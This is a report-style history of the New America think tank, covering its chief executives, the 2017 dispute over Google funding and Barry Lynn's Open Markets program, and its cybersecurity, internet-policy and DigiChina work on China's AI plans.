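# New America: its leaders and their work on AI, cybersecurity and Chinese technology policy

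## New America and its chief executives, 1999 to 2026

New America is a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., whose researchers and writers study public problems and argue for particular policies. Ted Halstead, Michael Lind, Sherle Schwenninger and Walter Russell Mead founded it in 1999 as the New America Foundation. Its staff work on education, employment, family policy, elections, national security and technology. News outlets often describe it as liberal or left-leaning, although its leaders have long presented it as nonpartisan. In 2024 it had 196 staff, revenue of about $37.2 million, expenses of about $41.3 million and net assets of about $52.3 million. The deficit need not mean trouble, because non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it and spend it later.

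New America's donors include large foundations (Ford, Gates and MacArthur among them), wealthy individuals, and companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet. Much of this money is tied to particular programs, and the organisation has always found it harder to raise money for general costs. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018), a magazine article that draws on internal budget papers and interviews with more than three dozen current and former staff, gives the fullest account of how this works. From the beginning, program directors raised their own funds, paid a fraction of their budgets to the centre, and had a good deal of freedom in what they studied. The chief executive controlled what the programs shared, including the name, the building and the central fundraising office, and ultimately decided who could stay.

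Vice presidents now sit between the chief executive and the program directors. New America's *Who We Are* lists Lilian Coral as vice president for technology and democracy, Peter Bergen for global studies and fellows, and Kevin Carey for education and work. Individual programs have their own directors, such as Prem Trivedi at the Open Technology Institute (OTI), which works on internet and technology policy. A board of directors oversees the organisation, and some board members have been major donors.

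### Halstead and Coll, 1999 to 2013

Halstead, the first chief executive, was 30 in 1999 and had already founded an environmental think tank in California. He persuaded the broadcaster Bill Moyers to back a new institute by arguing that Washington's existing ones were too partisan, bureaucratic and beholden to donors. His would occupy "the radical center", a phrase he and Lind used as the title of a 2001 book. New America gave fellowships to little-known writers in their twenties and thirties and helped them publish in national newspapers. The first fellows included the journalist Jonathan Chait and the political scientist Jacob Hacker. The annual budget grew from about $1 million to $3 million in two years.

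Halstead also found donors in Silicon Valley, where technology executives had mostly stayed away from Washington until then. Eric Schmidt, who ran the software firm Novell and later Google, was a founding member of the board. He said at the time that he did not necessarily expect New America to promote the industry's agenda, and that he might disagree with some of its ideas. He later became the board's chairman and still held that post in 2013, when he was also Google's executive chairman, according to Higher Ed Dive.

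New America took little corporate money in those years. Ray Boshara, a former vice president, told Cohen that New America turned down a million dollars from Walmart after he and Halstead discussed how the gift might affect its independence.

Steve Coll succeeded Halstead in 2007. Coll had been managing editor of the *Washington Post* and had won two Pulitzer Prizes, and his arrival made New America more attractive to journalists. He remembers a consensus that New America should stay wary of corporations. After 2009 it began to take government contracts, including millions of dollars' worth from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development for wireless networks that dissidents abroad could use. Steve Clemons, one of the first employees, objected that government money changes the character of an institution.

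The loose structure also produced open conflict. In 2012, five years before the dispute over Google, New America housed both Fix the Debt, a deficit-reduction campaign that called for cuts to Medicare and Social Security, and an economic growth program that wanted more public investment. Fix the Debt brought in publicity and a lot of money, most of it from Republican donors. Bernard Schwartz, a liberal board member who paid for the growth program and nearly all of the fellowships, was so uncomfortable with the campaign that he cut his ties with New America. Fix the Debt eventually left as well.

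### Slaughter's first four years

Coll announced in June 2012 that he would step down to write another book. On 3 April 2013 the foundation named Anne-Marie Slaughter as his successor, to start on 1 September, as reported in Princeton University's *Slaughter to lead New America Foundation* (2013). Slaughter is a scholar of international law and politics who had taught at the University of Chicago and Harvard before serving as dean of Princeton's school of public and international affairs from 2002 to 2009. She then became the first woman to serve as director of policy planning at the State Department, where she spent two years under Hillary Clinton. By 2013 the wider public knew her for "Why Women Still Can't Have It All", a 2012 essay in *The Atlantic* about work and family. She was also a longtime member of New America's board.

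The organisation she took over had about 140 staff and fellows and an annual budget of $20 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. By 2016 its revenue had reached $38 million, and by 2018 it employed more than 250 people. Slaughter moved the headquarters to a larger building a block from the White House, and the annual rent rose from $1.3 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2016. She enlarged the central administration, which her predecessors had kept deliberately small, and asked program directors to contribute more towards it. Sascha Meinrath, who led the technology policy program until 2014, complained to Cohen that the programs now supported the centre instead of the other way round. Slaughter also wanted New America to work outside Washington. In 2017 it opened an office in Indianapolis, started a master's degree in global security with Arizona State University and took on its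 first fellows in public interest technology, people with data skills who work on public problems.

This growth left the organisation more dependent on its next grant. It had no endowment, and internal papers forecast that its net assets would fall by $11 million in 2017. Slaughter's team answered that they had cut central costs and beaten their fundraising target that year. Corporate donations had risen from 5 percent of revenue in 2014 to 12 percent in 2016. Total revenue in 2024 was slightly below its 2016 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

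When a New America analyst criticised a partnership of the cable company Comcast in a blog post, Slaughter let a Comcast executive reply in the think tank's newsletter, over the objections of program directors. A spokesman said the post should have included a comment from Comcast and that the editorial team had chosen this remedy. In a call to Slaughter the following year, the chief executive of the battery company Sakti3 raised the idea of funding New America and complained about Steve LeVine, a fellow who was investigating the company. Slaughter took the complaint to LeVine's editor and later apologised to LeVine.

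### The dispute over Google's money, 2016 and 2017

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America program that studied monopolies and had become one of Washington's sharpest critics of large technology companies. Google and Schmidt's family foundation had together given New America about $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). By 2017, Schmidt was chairman emeritus of the think tank and executive chairman of Alphabet.

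The dispute began in June 2016, a year before it became public, when Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke on the dangers of corporate concentration. Slaughter, who was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist, emailed Lynn to ask why neither Google nor his colleagues had received notice of the event. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues and had asked OTI to co-sponsor it, which OTI declined to do, and that his team did not normally alert companies to its events. Slaughter wrote back that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK" about how he was imperilling funding for others.

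On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, then about $2.7 billion, for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The same day, Lynn published a statement of about 150 words, which appears on the Open Markets Institute's page *Open Markets Applauds the European Commission's Finding Against Google*. He congratulated the Commission, described Google's market power as "one of the most critical challenges" facing competition authorities, and urged American regulators to take a harder line. According to the *New York Times*, which first reported the story two months later, Schmidt told Slaughter that he was displeased, and the statement temporarily disappeared from New America's website. On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets and New America would have to part.

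Slaughter's email confirming this described the decision as "in no way based on the content" of Lynn's work and accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole", Fortune (2017) reported, following the *Times*. Each side has quoted these statements ever since. Lynn replied that he had understood from their conversation that Google's reaction was the reason. Slaughter denied it in her next email and wrote that his behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year. She gave him two months to turn the program, which had eight full-time employees, into an independent organisation. She also proposed that they agree on a common account of the separation, but Lynn went to the *Times*.

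The story appeared on 30 August, and New America dismissed Lynn that day. Within hours, New America (2017) published a statement in which Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal" to meet standards of openness and collegiality. On Twitter she first wrote that the story was false, then that its facts were "largely right" and its interpretation wrong. A few days later she set out her case in an essay, which The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017) quotes extensively. She regretted the word "false" and accused Lynn of having misled her directly. She explained that she had wanted to see the statement on the EU fine before publication so that she could warn Schmidt. Lynn's team had posted it while she was still on the phone with him. She argued that advance warning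 was "a defensible minimum courtesy" to funders and did not amount to censorship.

On 2 September, twenty-five current and former members of the fellowship program, most of them writers and academics, signed a letter of protest to the board. Later accounts sometimes wrongly call them employees. The Hill's *Think tank's fellows lash out over firing of Google critic* names Nikole Hannah-Jones, George Packer and Franklin Foer among them. The signers criticised the leadership's lack of transparency and asked for assurance that New America's work was "truly independent". They also stated that no donor or manager at New America had ever tried to influence their own work. Another fellow had already resigned on 31 August, and described the affair in the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*. Jonathan Soros, then co-chair of the board, wrote that Google had neither tried to interfere with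 Open Markets nor threatened to withdraw money.

The emails do not show whether Google asked for Lynn's removal. New America released three that Slaughter sent to Lynn, and *The Intercept* obtained Lynn's replies, but this correspondence cannot show what Schmidt or Google said to her. Nobody has published a demand or a threat from the company. Slaughter said the problem was Lynn's conduct towards colleagues, but that explanation is hard to separate from Google's funding. In both incidents documented in the emails, the 2016 conference and the 2017 statement, Lynn failed to give notice of work that Google would dislike. The harm Slaughter described to Lynn in 2016 was to other programs' grants. A donor in Google's position does not need to make threats, because a chief executive who has to keep two dozen budgets funded will anticipate its displeasure.

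Some evidence suggests that this caution spread beyond Open Markets. Foer, whose book *World Without Mind* attacks the large technology companies, told Cohen that in the months before the dispute New America had stepped down as main host of his New York book event and asked for a "balanced" panel. He heard that the head of fundraising feared a reaction from Google. New America disputed that account and pointed out that it had funded the writing of the book and promoted it heavily. After the *Times* story appeared, Slaughter cited the book as proof of the think tank's independence.

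The board kept Slaughter and hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees he spoke to were confident of its intellectual independence and did not think a funder had forced Lynn out. Morale was poor, though, and one of the founders told him that "money, not mission" drove the organisation. New America had previously named only its donors, but it began to publish the amount and purpose of each donation and set up a committee on reputation and risk. It chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn funders about unwelcome work, which was what Slaughter and Lynn had disagreed about. The question matters most for programs such as OTI, which studies the industry some donors come from. Readers can now look up who paid for New America's technology research, but the disclosures don't show whether anyone warned the donor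 before it was published.

Lynn took his program with him and by mid-September had launched it as the independent Open Markets Institute. Fortune (2017), citing Politico, reported that the institute would be larger than the program had been at New America.

### The later years and the 2026 handover

Slaughter stayed for almost nine more years. Lenny Mendonca became chair of the board in November 2017, and Helene Gayle, a public health physician who ran the Chicago Community Trust, followed him in 2019. New America (2019) announced at the same time that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was joining the board, so it still had a wealthy technology entrepreneur after Schmidt's time as chair. Mendonca was chair again by January 2024, and Sally Osberg held the post by 2025. Patrick Radden Keefe and Stephanie Valencia, two minor figures in the Google dispute, also became directors. Keefe,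 a *New Yorker* writer, had signed the fellows' letter. Valencia worked at Google in 2016, and Lynn had mentioned her request for advance notice in his emails.

Paul Butler succeeded Tyra Mariani as president on 1 February 2021 and also became New America's first "chief transformation officer". New America (2021) described him as an expert in strategy and operations with more than 20 years in media, entertainment and consulting. He had been chief operating officer of the consultancy sparks & honey and, before that, general manager of Aspire, a television network that the basketball player Magic Johnson launched. He has a law degree from Harvard. His task was to strengthen New America's internal processes, connect the work of its programs and lead, with Slaughter, an effort to centre the organisation on racial equity. From July 2023 he shared management of the organisation with Barry Howard,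 the chief operating officer, who oversees finance and operations and supervises some program areas.

On 22 April 2026 the London School of Economics (LSE) announced Slaughter's appointment as dean of its School of Public Policy, and New America announced its leadership transition the same day. She will join the school in January 2027 and take full charge in February, according to LSE's *Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2026). She left the chief executive's post at the end of June 2026, after nearly thirteen years, and remains at New America as a senior adviser, according to her Princeton University page, *Anne-Marie Slaughter*. Butler became interim chief executive and still held that post in the second half of 2026. He is New America's first leader whose career had been mainly in management; Halstead was an activist, Coll a reporter and Slaughter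 an academic.

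## Internet policy and cybersecurity programs, 2009 to 2021

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) was New America's main technology program under Coll and then Slaughter, and worked on internet access, privacy and surveillance. In 2015 New America added a Cybersecurity Initiative, in which OTI's lawyers and technologists worked with specialists in defence and foreign policy. The Initiative has since closed, but OTI still exists.

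### The heads of OTI

Sascha Meinrath founded OTI and led it as a vice president of New America. The Benton Institute's *New America Foundation Launches Open Technology Institute* lists research, fieldwork and developing new technology among OTI's original purposes. Penn State's *Sascha Meinrath*, a faculty page, dates the founding to 2008, but a later director called OTI ten years old in April 2019, which fits a launch in 2009. Meinrath wanted to protect consumers against the telephone and wireless companies, partly through technology. According to New America's *Sascha Meinrath*, he launched the Commotion Wireless Project, which gave communities tools to build their own local "mesh" networks, in which devices pass data to one another instead of relying on a company's central equipment. In 2014 he moved to X-Lab, a technology policy venture that began inside New America, and he later took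 a chair in telecommunications at Penn State.

Alan Davidson succeeded him on 31 March 2014. According to the Benton Institute's *New America Announces New Leadership and Program on Technology*, Davidson had promoted civil liberties online at the Center for Democracy and Technology from 1995 and founded Google's Washington policy office in 2005. He wanted engineers and lawyers to work together on policy for a free and fair internet. On 27 May 2015 New America announced that he was leaving to become the Commerce Department's director of digital economy and senior adviser to the secretary.

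Kevin Bankston, OTI's policy director, took over. He had worked at the American Civil Liberties Union and then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he was a lead counsel in lawsuits against the National Security Agency (NSA) and AT&T over warrantless wiretapping. His main concern was government surveillance, and before joining OTI he had organised a coalition of companies and advocacy groups that demanded more openness about it. In June 2019 he went to Facebook as a director of privacy policy, responsible for privacy in new technologies such as AI. He had often criticised the company, and in an open letter, New America's *Passing the Torch to OTI's Next Generation* (2019), he wrote that he was going because of that record. He believed Facebook was changing course and that he could do more for its billions of users from inside, and he asked his former allies to keep up the pressure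 on the company.

Sarah Morris, his deputy, was a lawyer who had been at OTI since 2011. She led OTI's *Cost of Connectivity* studies and argued for affordable broadband and an open internet, in which network providers treat all lawful traffic alike. Morris left at the end of February 2022. New America's *OTI Director Sarah Morris to Join NTIA as Senior Advisor* (2022) gives 28 February as her first day at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that Davidson by then headed. The agency was preparing to spend billions of dollars on internet access. Morris later became its acting deputy administrator. OTI's chief of staff, Chhaya Kapadia, served as its interim director, and Lilian Coral later led the institute.

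Davidson came to OTI after running Google's policy office, and Bankston left OTI for Facebook. These moves gave OTI personal ties to the technology industry, in addition to the financial ties that became public in the dispute over Google's funding. They don't show that either company shaped OTI's positions, and Bankston's criticism of Facebook suggests some independence.

### How New America built the Cybersecurity Initiative

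New America introduced the Cybersecurity Initiative in February 2015, with the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation as its main partner. In *What is the Cybersecurity initiative?* (2015), New America's staff argued that governments and companies were spending more on security every year without understanding the problem much better. They said that privacy advocates, businesses, soldiers and diplomats each saw part of the problem and seldom worked together. The Initiative would therefore build networks of American and foreign contributors, hold an annual conference and regular roundtables, and publish reports and databases. The staff expected members of these networks to disagree.

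The choice of leaders reflected this. Bankston and Ian Wallace were the first co-directors, according to New America's (2015) team biographies. Wallace had been an official in the British Ministry of Defence, with postings to Pristina, Basra and Baghdad, and had helped develop cyber links between the British and American militaries while at the embassy in Washington. He then spent two years at the Brookings Institution. Peter W. Singer, who had also worked at Brookings and had written books on military contractors, robots and cyberwar, was the strategist. Tim Maurer became head of research and directed a project on cyber norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace. Robert Morgus, a researcher at OTI, had graduated from college in 2013. Megan Garcia, who led work on women in cybersecurity, had been a program officer at the Hewlett Foundation, where she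 oversaw the creation of its cyber program.

Bankston seems to have been co-director only briefly. He took charge of OTI three months after the launch, and by March 2016 the program for the second annual conference (New America, 2016) listed him only as OTI's director. It still listed Wallace as "co-director" but named nobody else in that role. Later biographies call Wallace the director, and BENS's *Ian Wallace* credits him with founding the Initiative.

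The launch conference took place in Washington on 23 February 2015. The main speaker was Admiral Mike Rogers, who headed both US Cyber Command and the NSA, the agency Bankston had sued. Other speakers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Yahoo's head of security and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. CNN and C-SPAN streamed the event, and more than 3,600 people watched, according to Arizona State University's *Cybersecurity for a New America*.

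In June 2015 the Initiative chose its first 16 fellows for one-year terms. Each was to write a policy paper about one large idea. New America's *Cybersecurity Fellows Announced* (2015) lists subjects ranging from cyber insurance and the market for software flaws to lessons from biosecurity. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, chose the moral case for "hacking back" at attackers, and Adam Elkus, a doctoral student, chose artificial intelligence in cybersecurity. Singer also hosted a podcast with Sara Sorcher of the *Christian Science Monitor*, and their guests included the Army's top cyber commander and the White House cybersecurity coordinator.

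### Singer and Wallace on war and the military

Singer testified about future war before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 November 2015. He drew on *Ghost Fleet*, his new novel about a war between great powers, which he had researched in the same way as his nonfiction. In *The Lessons of World War 3*, Singer (2015) argued that a war between the United States and China had become thinkable again and that American forces were preparing for it badly. He did not claim that war was inevitable.

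Singer explained that American planners had assumed since 1945 that their weapons would be about a generation ahead of any enemy's. Three things were eroding that lead. Hackers linked to foreign states were stealing American designs, so the United States was paying for part of its rivals' research. China's own research spending had passed the European Union's and was on course to match American spending within five years. And anyone could now buy advanced technology off the shelf. Singer expected the next advances to include more autonomous drones, lasers, very fast missiles, and AI that would speed up decisions in battle.

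A great power would also fight in space and cyberspace, where American forces were vulnerable. They depended on a few expensive satellites. Singer told the senators that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in every major weapons program, and that many new weapons contained microchips made in countries the United States might have to fight. He recommended "deterrence by denial", or making an attack unlikely to achieve anything. For example, many small, cheap satellites would be harder to knock out than a few large ones, and Estonia had become much more secure after it suffered cyberattacks, partly by creating a volunteer-style Cyber Defense League.

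Most of Singer's criticism concerned the way the Pentagon buys weapons. It committed to huge orders before testing a system properly, and most of its ten largest programs were more than 18 years old. Promising inventions failed to get from the laboratory to full production because they threatened an existing program. Singer wanted large experimental exercises like those of the 1920s and 1930s, more competitive war colleges, and a willingness to discard old equipment. He told the committee that what it eliminated would matter as well as what it funded, but he did not say which programs to cancel. Cancelling programs was the hardest part of his advice for senators to follow, since every large program has contractors and supporters in Congress.

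Wallace was more worried about giving the armed forces too much to do. He made his main argument in November 2013, before he joined New America, at a defence conference in Seoul. In *The Military Role in National Cybersecurity Governance*, Wallace (2013) divided cyber threats into espionage, subversion, sabotage and crime, with war as a rare fifth case. He argued that nearly all attacks fall short of what would be an act of war in the physical world, so a military response is often unwise and may be illegal.

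He accepted that governments have good reasons to turn to the military. It has money, trained people and often the best intelligence. But if companies expect soldiers to protect them, they have less reason to protect themselves. Effective defence also requires a constant presence on the networks being defended, and few companies would welcome the military there. Wallace therefore matched the response to the threat:

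- Theft of secrets from governments and defence contractors was the most serious danger and would almost always justify government action.
- For power, finance and other critical infrastructure, he preferred regulation and economic incentives, with the military ready to support the response to a major attack.
- States could answer commercial espionage with sanctions.
- Cybercrime belonged to the police, who were already working across borders. In 2013 the FBI and Microsoft had disrupted a network that criminals had used to steal over $500 million.

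A month earlier, in *Cyber Security* (2013), Wallace had argued that talk of "cyberwar" makes civilians complacent and can push the military towards needlessly aggressive doctrine. He was answering a reader, not Singer, but his point also applies to testimony that discusses cybersecurity mainly in terms of a future world war.

US Cyber Command later moved away from Wallace's position. It developed "persistent engagement", based on the same observation that rivals apply constant pressure below the level of war. War on the Rocks describes an approach in which the military leads the response to intrusions into infrastructure and the theft of intellectual property, where Wallace preferred civilian measures. On this view, a military that waits for an act of war fails to respond to most of the damage. To answer this, Wallace would have to rely on his claim that military protection weakens companies'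 own defences by reducing their incentive to protect themselves. He presented this as a likely effect and offered no measurements.

### Maurer on response teams and norms

Wallace suggested that governments support more computer emergency teams as one alternative to military action. Maurer studied how such teams, also called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), should work. They are groups of technical experts who help an organisation or country deal with attacks and software flaws. Maurer had worked on humanitarian aid at the United Nations, and at the launch conference he moderated a panel on whether the world needed a "Cyber Red Cross", a neutral body that would help victims across borders. In July 2015 he and Isabel Skierka argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Challenges Facing Computer Security Incident Response Teams* that governments should protect the teams'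 independence from other political aims.

New America and the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin published the full argument that November in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka and colleagues, 2015). Maurer was the fourth author. The European Union and the Dutch foreign ministry funded the report, which drew on interviews with 67 experts and practitioners. By one count 89 countries had a national team, and by another 102. Some teams sat in ministries, some inside police or intelligence bodies, and a few outside government.

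The paper argues for independent response teams because agencies have different aims after an attack. A response team wants to repair the system and fix the vulnerability. The police want evidence, which a response team may destroy when it wipes a server. An intelligence agency may want to keep the vulnerability secret and use it against its own targets. A company has a reason not to report an attack if it suspects the report will reach the police or spies, and foreign teams may withhold information for the same reason. Response teams cannot work without such reports. In 2011 the Dutch company DigiNotar hid a breach for more than a month, and the Dutch response team learned of it from its German counterpart after a Gmail user in Iran had raised the alarm.

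Governments could leave these relationships informal, create official channels between the team and other agencies, or separate them completely. Informal arrangements are flexible but breed suspicion. Official channels let outsiders see what they are dealing with, although some may then refuse to cooperate. Separation should increase trust, but it cuts the team off from useful intelligence. Morgus and colleagues considered separation ideal and then allowed an exception for the police, because only they can arrest attackers. They made four sets of recommendations:

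1. Governments should publish a clear mandate for the team and keep it out of censorship, spying and offensive operations.
2. The team should not belong or report to a police or intelligence agency, and should disclose its funding.
3. Written rules should govern what it passes to other agencies, with personal details removed where possible.
4. Researchers should survey response teams regularly to find out what makes cooperation work.

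The fourth recommendation points to a weakness in the evidence linking independence to trust. That evidence comes mainly from interviews, mostly with people in Europe and the United States. The authors also acknowledged that governments which use networks for surveillance were unlikely to follow their advice. A later legal article, *Are Cyber Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs) Redundant*, says that national laws make it harder for teams to share data. Those laws would still apply to an independent team.

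The report was also meant to support a new international norm. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage one another's authorised response teams or use their own for malicious activity abroad. Morgus and colleagues endorsed the norm but pointed out that nobody had defined "authorised" or "harm". Also in 2015, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would support the theft of intellectual property through hacking. In a 2017 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Maurer and Jason Healey of Columbia University suggested that 2015 could be called the year of global cyber norms. They noted that the agreements were political and not legally binding, and that the 2016 US election had made their future uncertain.

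Others doubted that Washington could lead this effort. Good Authority's *Why it's so hard to create norms in cyberspace* (2015) summarises a policy brief's argument, based on political science research, that the United States would struggle to shape norms unless it substantially changed other policies. The response-team report gives this objection some support, since it describes intelligence agencies that weakened security standards and required companies to build in security holes. A government that does this will have trouble persuading others to leave networks alone.

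### Morgus on the undecided states

Agreements about particular targets did not settle the larger disagreement over how far governments should control the internet. Maurer and Morgus had earlier used states' voting records to study this question. In *Time*, they drew attention to "swing states" such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, whose choices would help decide the internet's future.

Morgus developed the idea with Jocelyn Woolbright and Justin Sherman in *The Digital Deciders* (October 2018). They argued that the most important norm was whether the internet should be global and open to the free flow of content or closed and under tight national control. Some governments had already chosen, but the outcome would depend at least as much on domestic politics in the countries that had not, which they called the Digital Deciders. A diplomat who wants an open internet should therefore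 pay attention to new laws in these countries as well as to negotiations at the United Nations.

*The Digital Deciders* sorted countries into four groups: "sovereign and controlled", "global and open", the Digital Deciders, and a separate group for the least developed and smallest countries. Readers could make their own rankings with an online tool. Some of the data came from a survey in which experts scored countries from 0 to 10, for instance on how freely content flowed there. The *Digital Deciders Methodology* lists 22 respondents, six of them anonymous. The named respondents include Morgus; Wallace; Drew Herrick, a former fellow of the Initiative; and Graham Webster, who led its DigiChina translation project. With so small a panel, the views of people close to the project could noticeably affect the scores.

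Since then, many governments appear to have been moving towards national control of the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an internet breaking up into "splinternets" as countries grow reluctant to cooperate on common standards. This is discouraging for supporters of an open internet, though it is consistent with the view of Morgus and his co-authors that the matter was undecided when they wrote.

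### The end of the Initiative

Maurer was the first of the main researchers to leave. By 2016 he was co-leading the Cyber Policy Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment (Healey and Maurer, 2016). Wallace stayed until about the end of the decade. On 8 April 2020, the German Marshall Fund (2020) announced that he had joined it as a senior fellow, and described him as the former director of New America's initiative. He later led the State Department's support for Ukraine's cyber defence, then became deputy chief strategy officer at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

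The Initiative was still active on 22 October 2019, when one of its senior fellows, Niloofar Razi Howe (2019), testified to a House subcommittee. New America now lists it as a former program but gives no closing date. It probably wound down around the time Wallace left, although it may have continued for a while without him. DigiChina, whose transfer Wallace helped to arrange, completed its move to Stanford in 2021. OTI would have been a logical program to take over the rest of the work, since it had supplied much of the staff and already dealt with encryption and surveillance. But New America does not appear to have named a successor, and it is unclear whether any program formally took over.

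## DigiChina at New America, 2017 to 2021

DigiChina translates Chinese documents on technology policy into English and explains them. It began in 2017 as part of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, which Ian Wallace directed, and continued at Stanford University after the Initiative closed. One of its first major translations was of the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

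### People, method and money

DigiChina's founders worked at think tanks, consultancies and universities, and wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who could not read them. Graham Webster recalls in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election, that they started informally and then approached New America. People in Washington often told him that nobody could know what China was doing on technology because it was all secret. He answered that the political system is often opaque, but anyone who reads Chinese can learn a lot about what the government is planning.

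Webster ran the project, first as coordinating editor and later as editor in chief. As a journalist in Beijing, he had written about the Chinese internet for CNET News. From 2012 to 2017 he was responsible for Yale Law School's "Track II" dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts and former officials discuss difficult problems, according to *Graham Webster*, a biography published by Stanford's CISAC. Rogier Creemers, a cofounder, worked at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Paul Triolo had followed China's rise as a technology power for more than 25 years in the US government, and was now at the consultancy Eurasia Group. Elsa Kania was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, by January 2018.

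The group chose public documents such as laws, regulations, plans and political speeches, which specialists translated and introduced with an explanation of their context. In January 2018, for example, Triolo and Kania (2018) published *Translation*, an English version of a three-year AI plan from China's industry ministry, with Webster as editor. The introduction described the plan as one of several documents that added detail to the larger 2017 plan, and linked to the Chinese text. The ministry's plan set targets that outsiders could check, such as 96 percent average accuracy in Chinese speech recognition by 2020. Published plans cannot show which promises officials will keep, so DigiChina also published analysis by people who followed the companies and ministries involved.

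DigiChina received early funding from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint program of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Its partner, the Leiden Asia Centre, contributed staff and student researchers. The Ford Foundation later gave a grant that Webster said would "keep the lights on for two years". By the time of the Stanford interview, DigiChina had published more than 80 translations and analyses, and more than 40 people had contributed, from students to experienced government analysts.

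### The 2017 AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the English text as *Full Translation* twelve days later. Triolo and Kania were the other two translators, and John Costello, a fellow of the Cybersecurity Initiative, commented on a draft.

The plan's drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and a new engine of economic growth. They also wanted to use it for healthcare, pensions, the courts and the monitoring of public opinion. In their view China already led the world in voice and image recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. But they admitted that it had produced no major original results in basic theory or core algorithms, lacked high-end chips and had far too few top researchers. They set goals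 for three dates:

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws, and the ability to assess AI's safety |
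| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion in 2017) | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The translators did not fully agree about what the plan meant. Alongside the translation, they published a three-part analysis in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017).

Creemers explained the plan as a product of central planning. Chinese policymakers begin by naming the main tension of their period, which in 2017 was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. They then break this into many smaller problems, which they have looked to science and technology to solve since Deng Xiaoping's time. Creemers thought the AIDP was "not a moonshot", because a moon landing is a single clear objective and the plan was a wish list that barely explained how to meet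 its goals beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to keep rival agencies happy. He still expected the government to invest considerable resources, and warned foreigners against reading the plan as a bid for world domination, because military modernisation was one of many goals, including cheaper healthcare for an ageing population and better transport.

Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was declining, was using AI to stay relevant. Private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers, so officials were unlikely to lead the work. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, possibly for reasons that had little to do with the plan. They questioned what leading in AI would mean, since a system that excelled in Chinese might not sell where people spoke other languages.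 They praised the early attention to regulation and ethics as "uncommonly foresighted".

Kania took the government's ambitions more seriously. She thought China might surpass the United States, citing the detailed research agenda, the funding and the programs to train or recruit talent. "Indigenous innovation", the policy of developing technology at home, would first draw on foreign acquisitions and research centres, and China would need these less as its own abilities grew. She also stressed "military-civil fusion", the sharing of research between civilian institutions and the armed forces, but cautioned that breakthroughs would not always move easily from one to the other.

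The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the translation in its *In Their Own Words*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, cited it nearly nine years later in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

### What DigiChina found next

In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) examined what the government had done in the seven months since the plan's release. Jimmy Goodrich worked for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The ministries had set up an office with 16 member agencies and named four companies to a "national team": Alibaba for smart cities, Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice recognition. All four were already doing this work. Triolo and Goodrich concluded that the state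 was riding a wave of private development, and that officials seemed keen to take credit for it.

Triolo and Goodrich rejected press reports that China had overtaken the United States in AI. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, against 38 percent for American ones, but China had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programs, while the United States had many dozens. No Chinese company was a serious competitor in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train AI systems. The Chinese government was spending over $40 billion on memory chips and chip factories and comparatively little on processors for AI. They expected public money to help most when cities began buying AI systems.

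DigiChina's first special report, *AI Policy and China: Realities of State-Led Development*, came out in October 2019 with work from 14 specialists. The project's editors now described the AIDP's numerical targets as probably "educated guesses". Several contributors used Chinese sources to show that people in the industry were more worried than foreign headlines suggested.

In DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner found that most AI work depended on two American software frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Baidu's alternative trailed them by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity. Chinese AI chips could mostly run finished models but not train them, and one Chinese company's computing centre used 14,000 GPUs. Laskai and Toner disagreed with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who had argued that such dependence hardly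 mattered because the great breakthrough had already happened and the money was now in applying it. They replied that basic research laboratories were still producing steady advances. They thought American policy might decide whether China developed its own technology base, since closing off American technology would give Chinese developers a reason to build their own at any cost.

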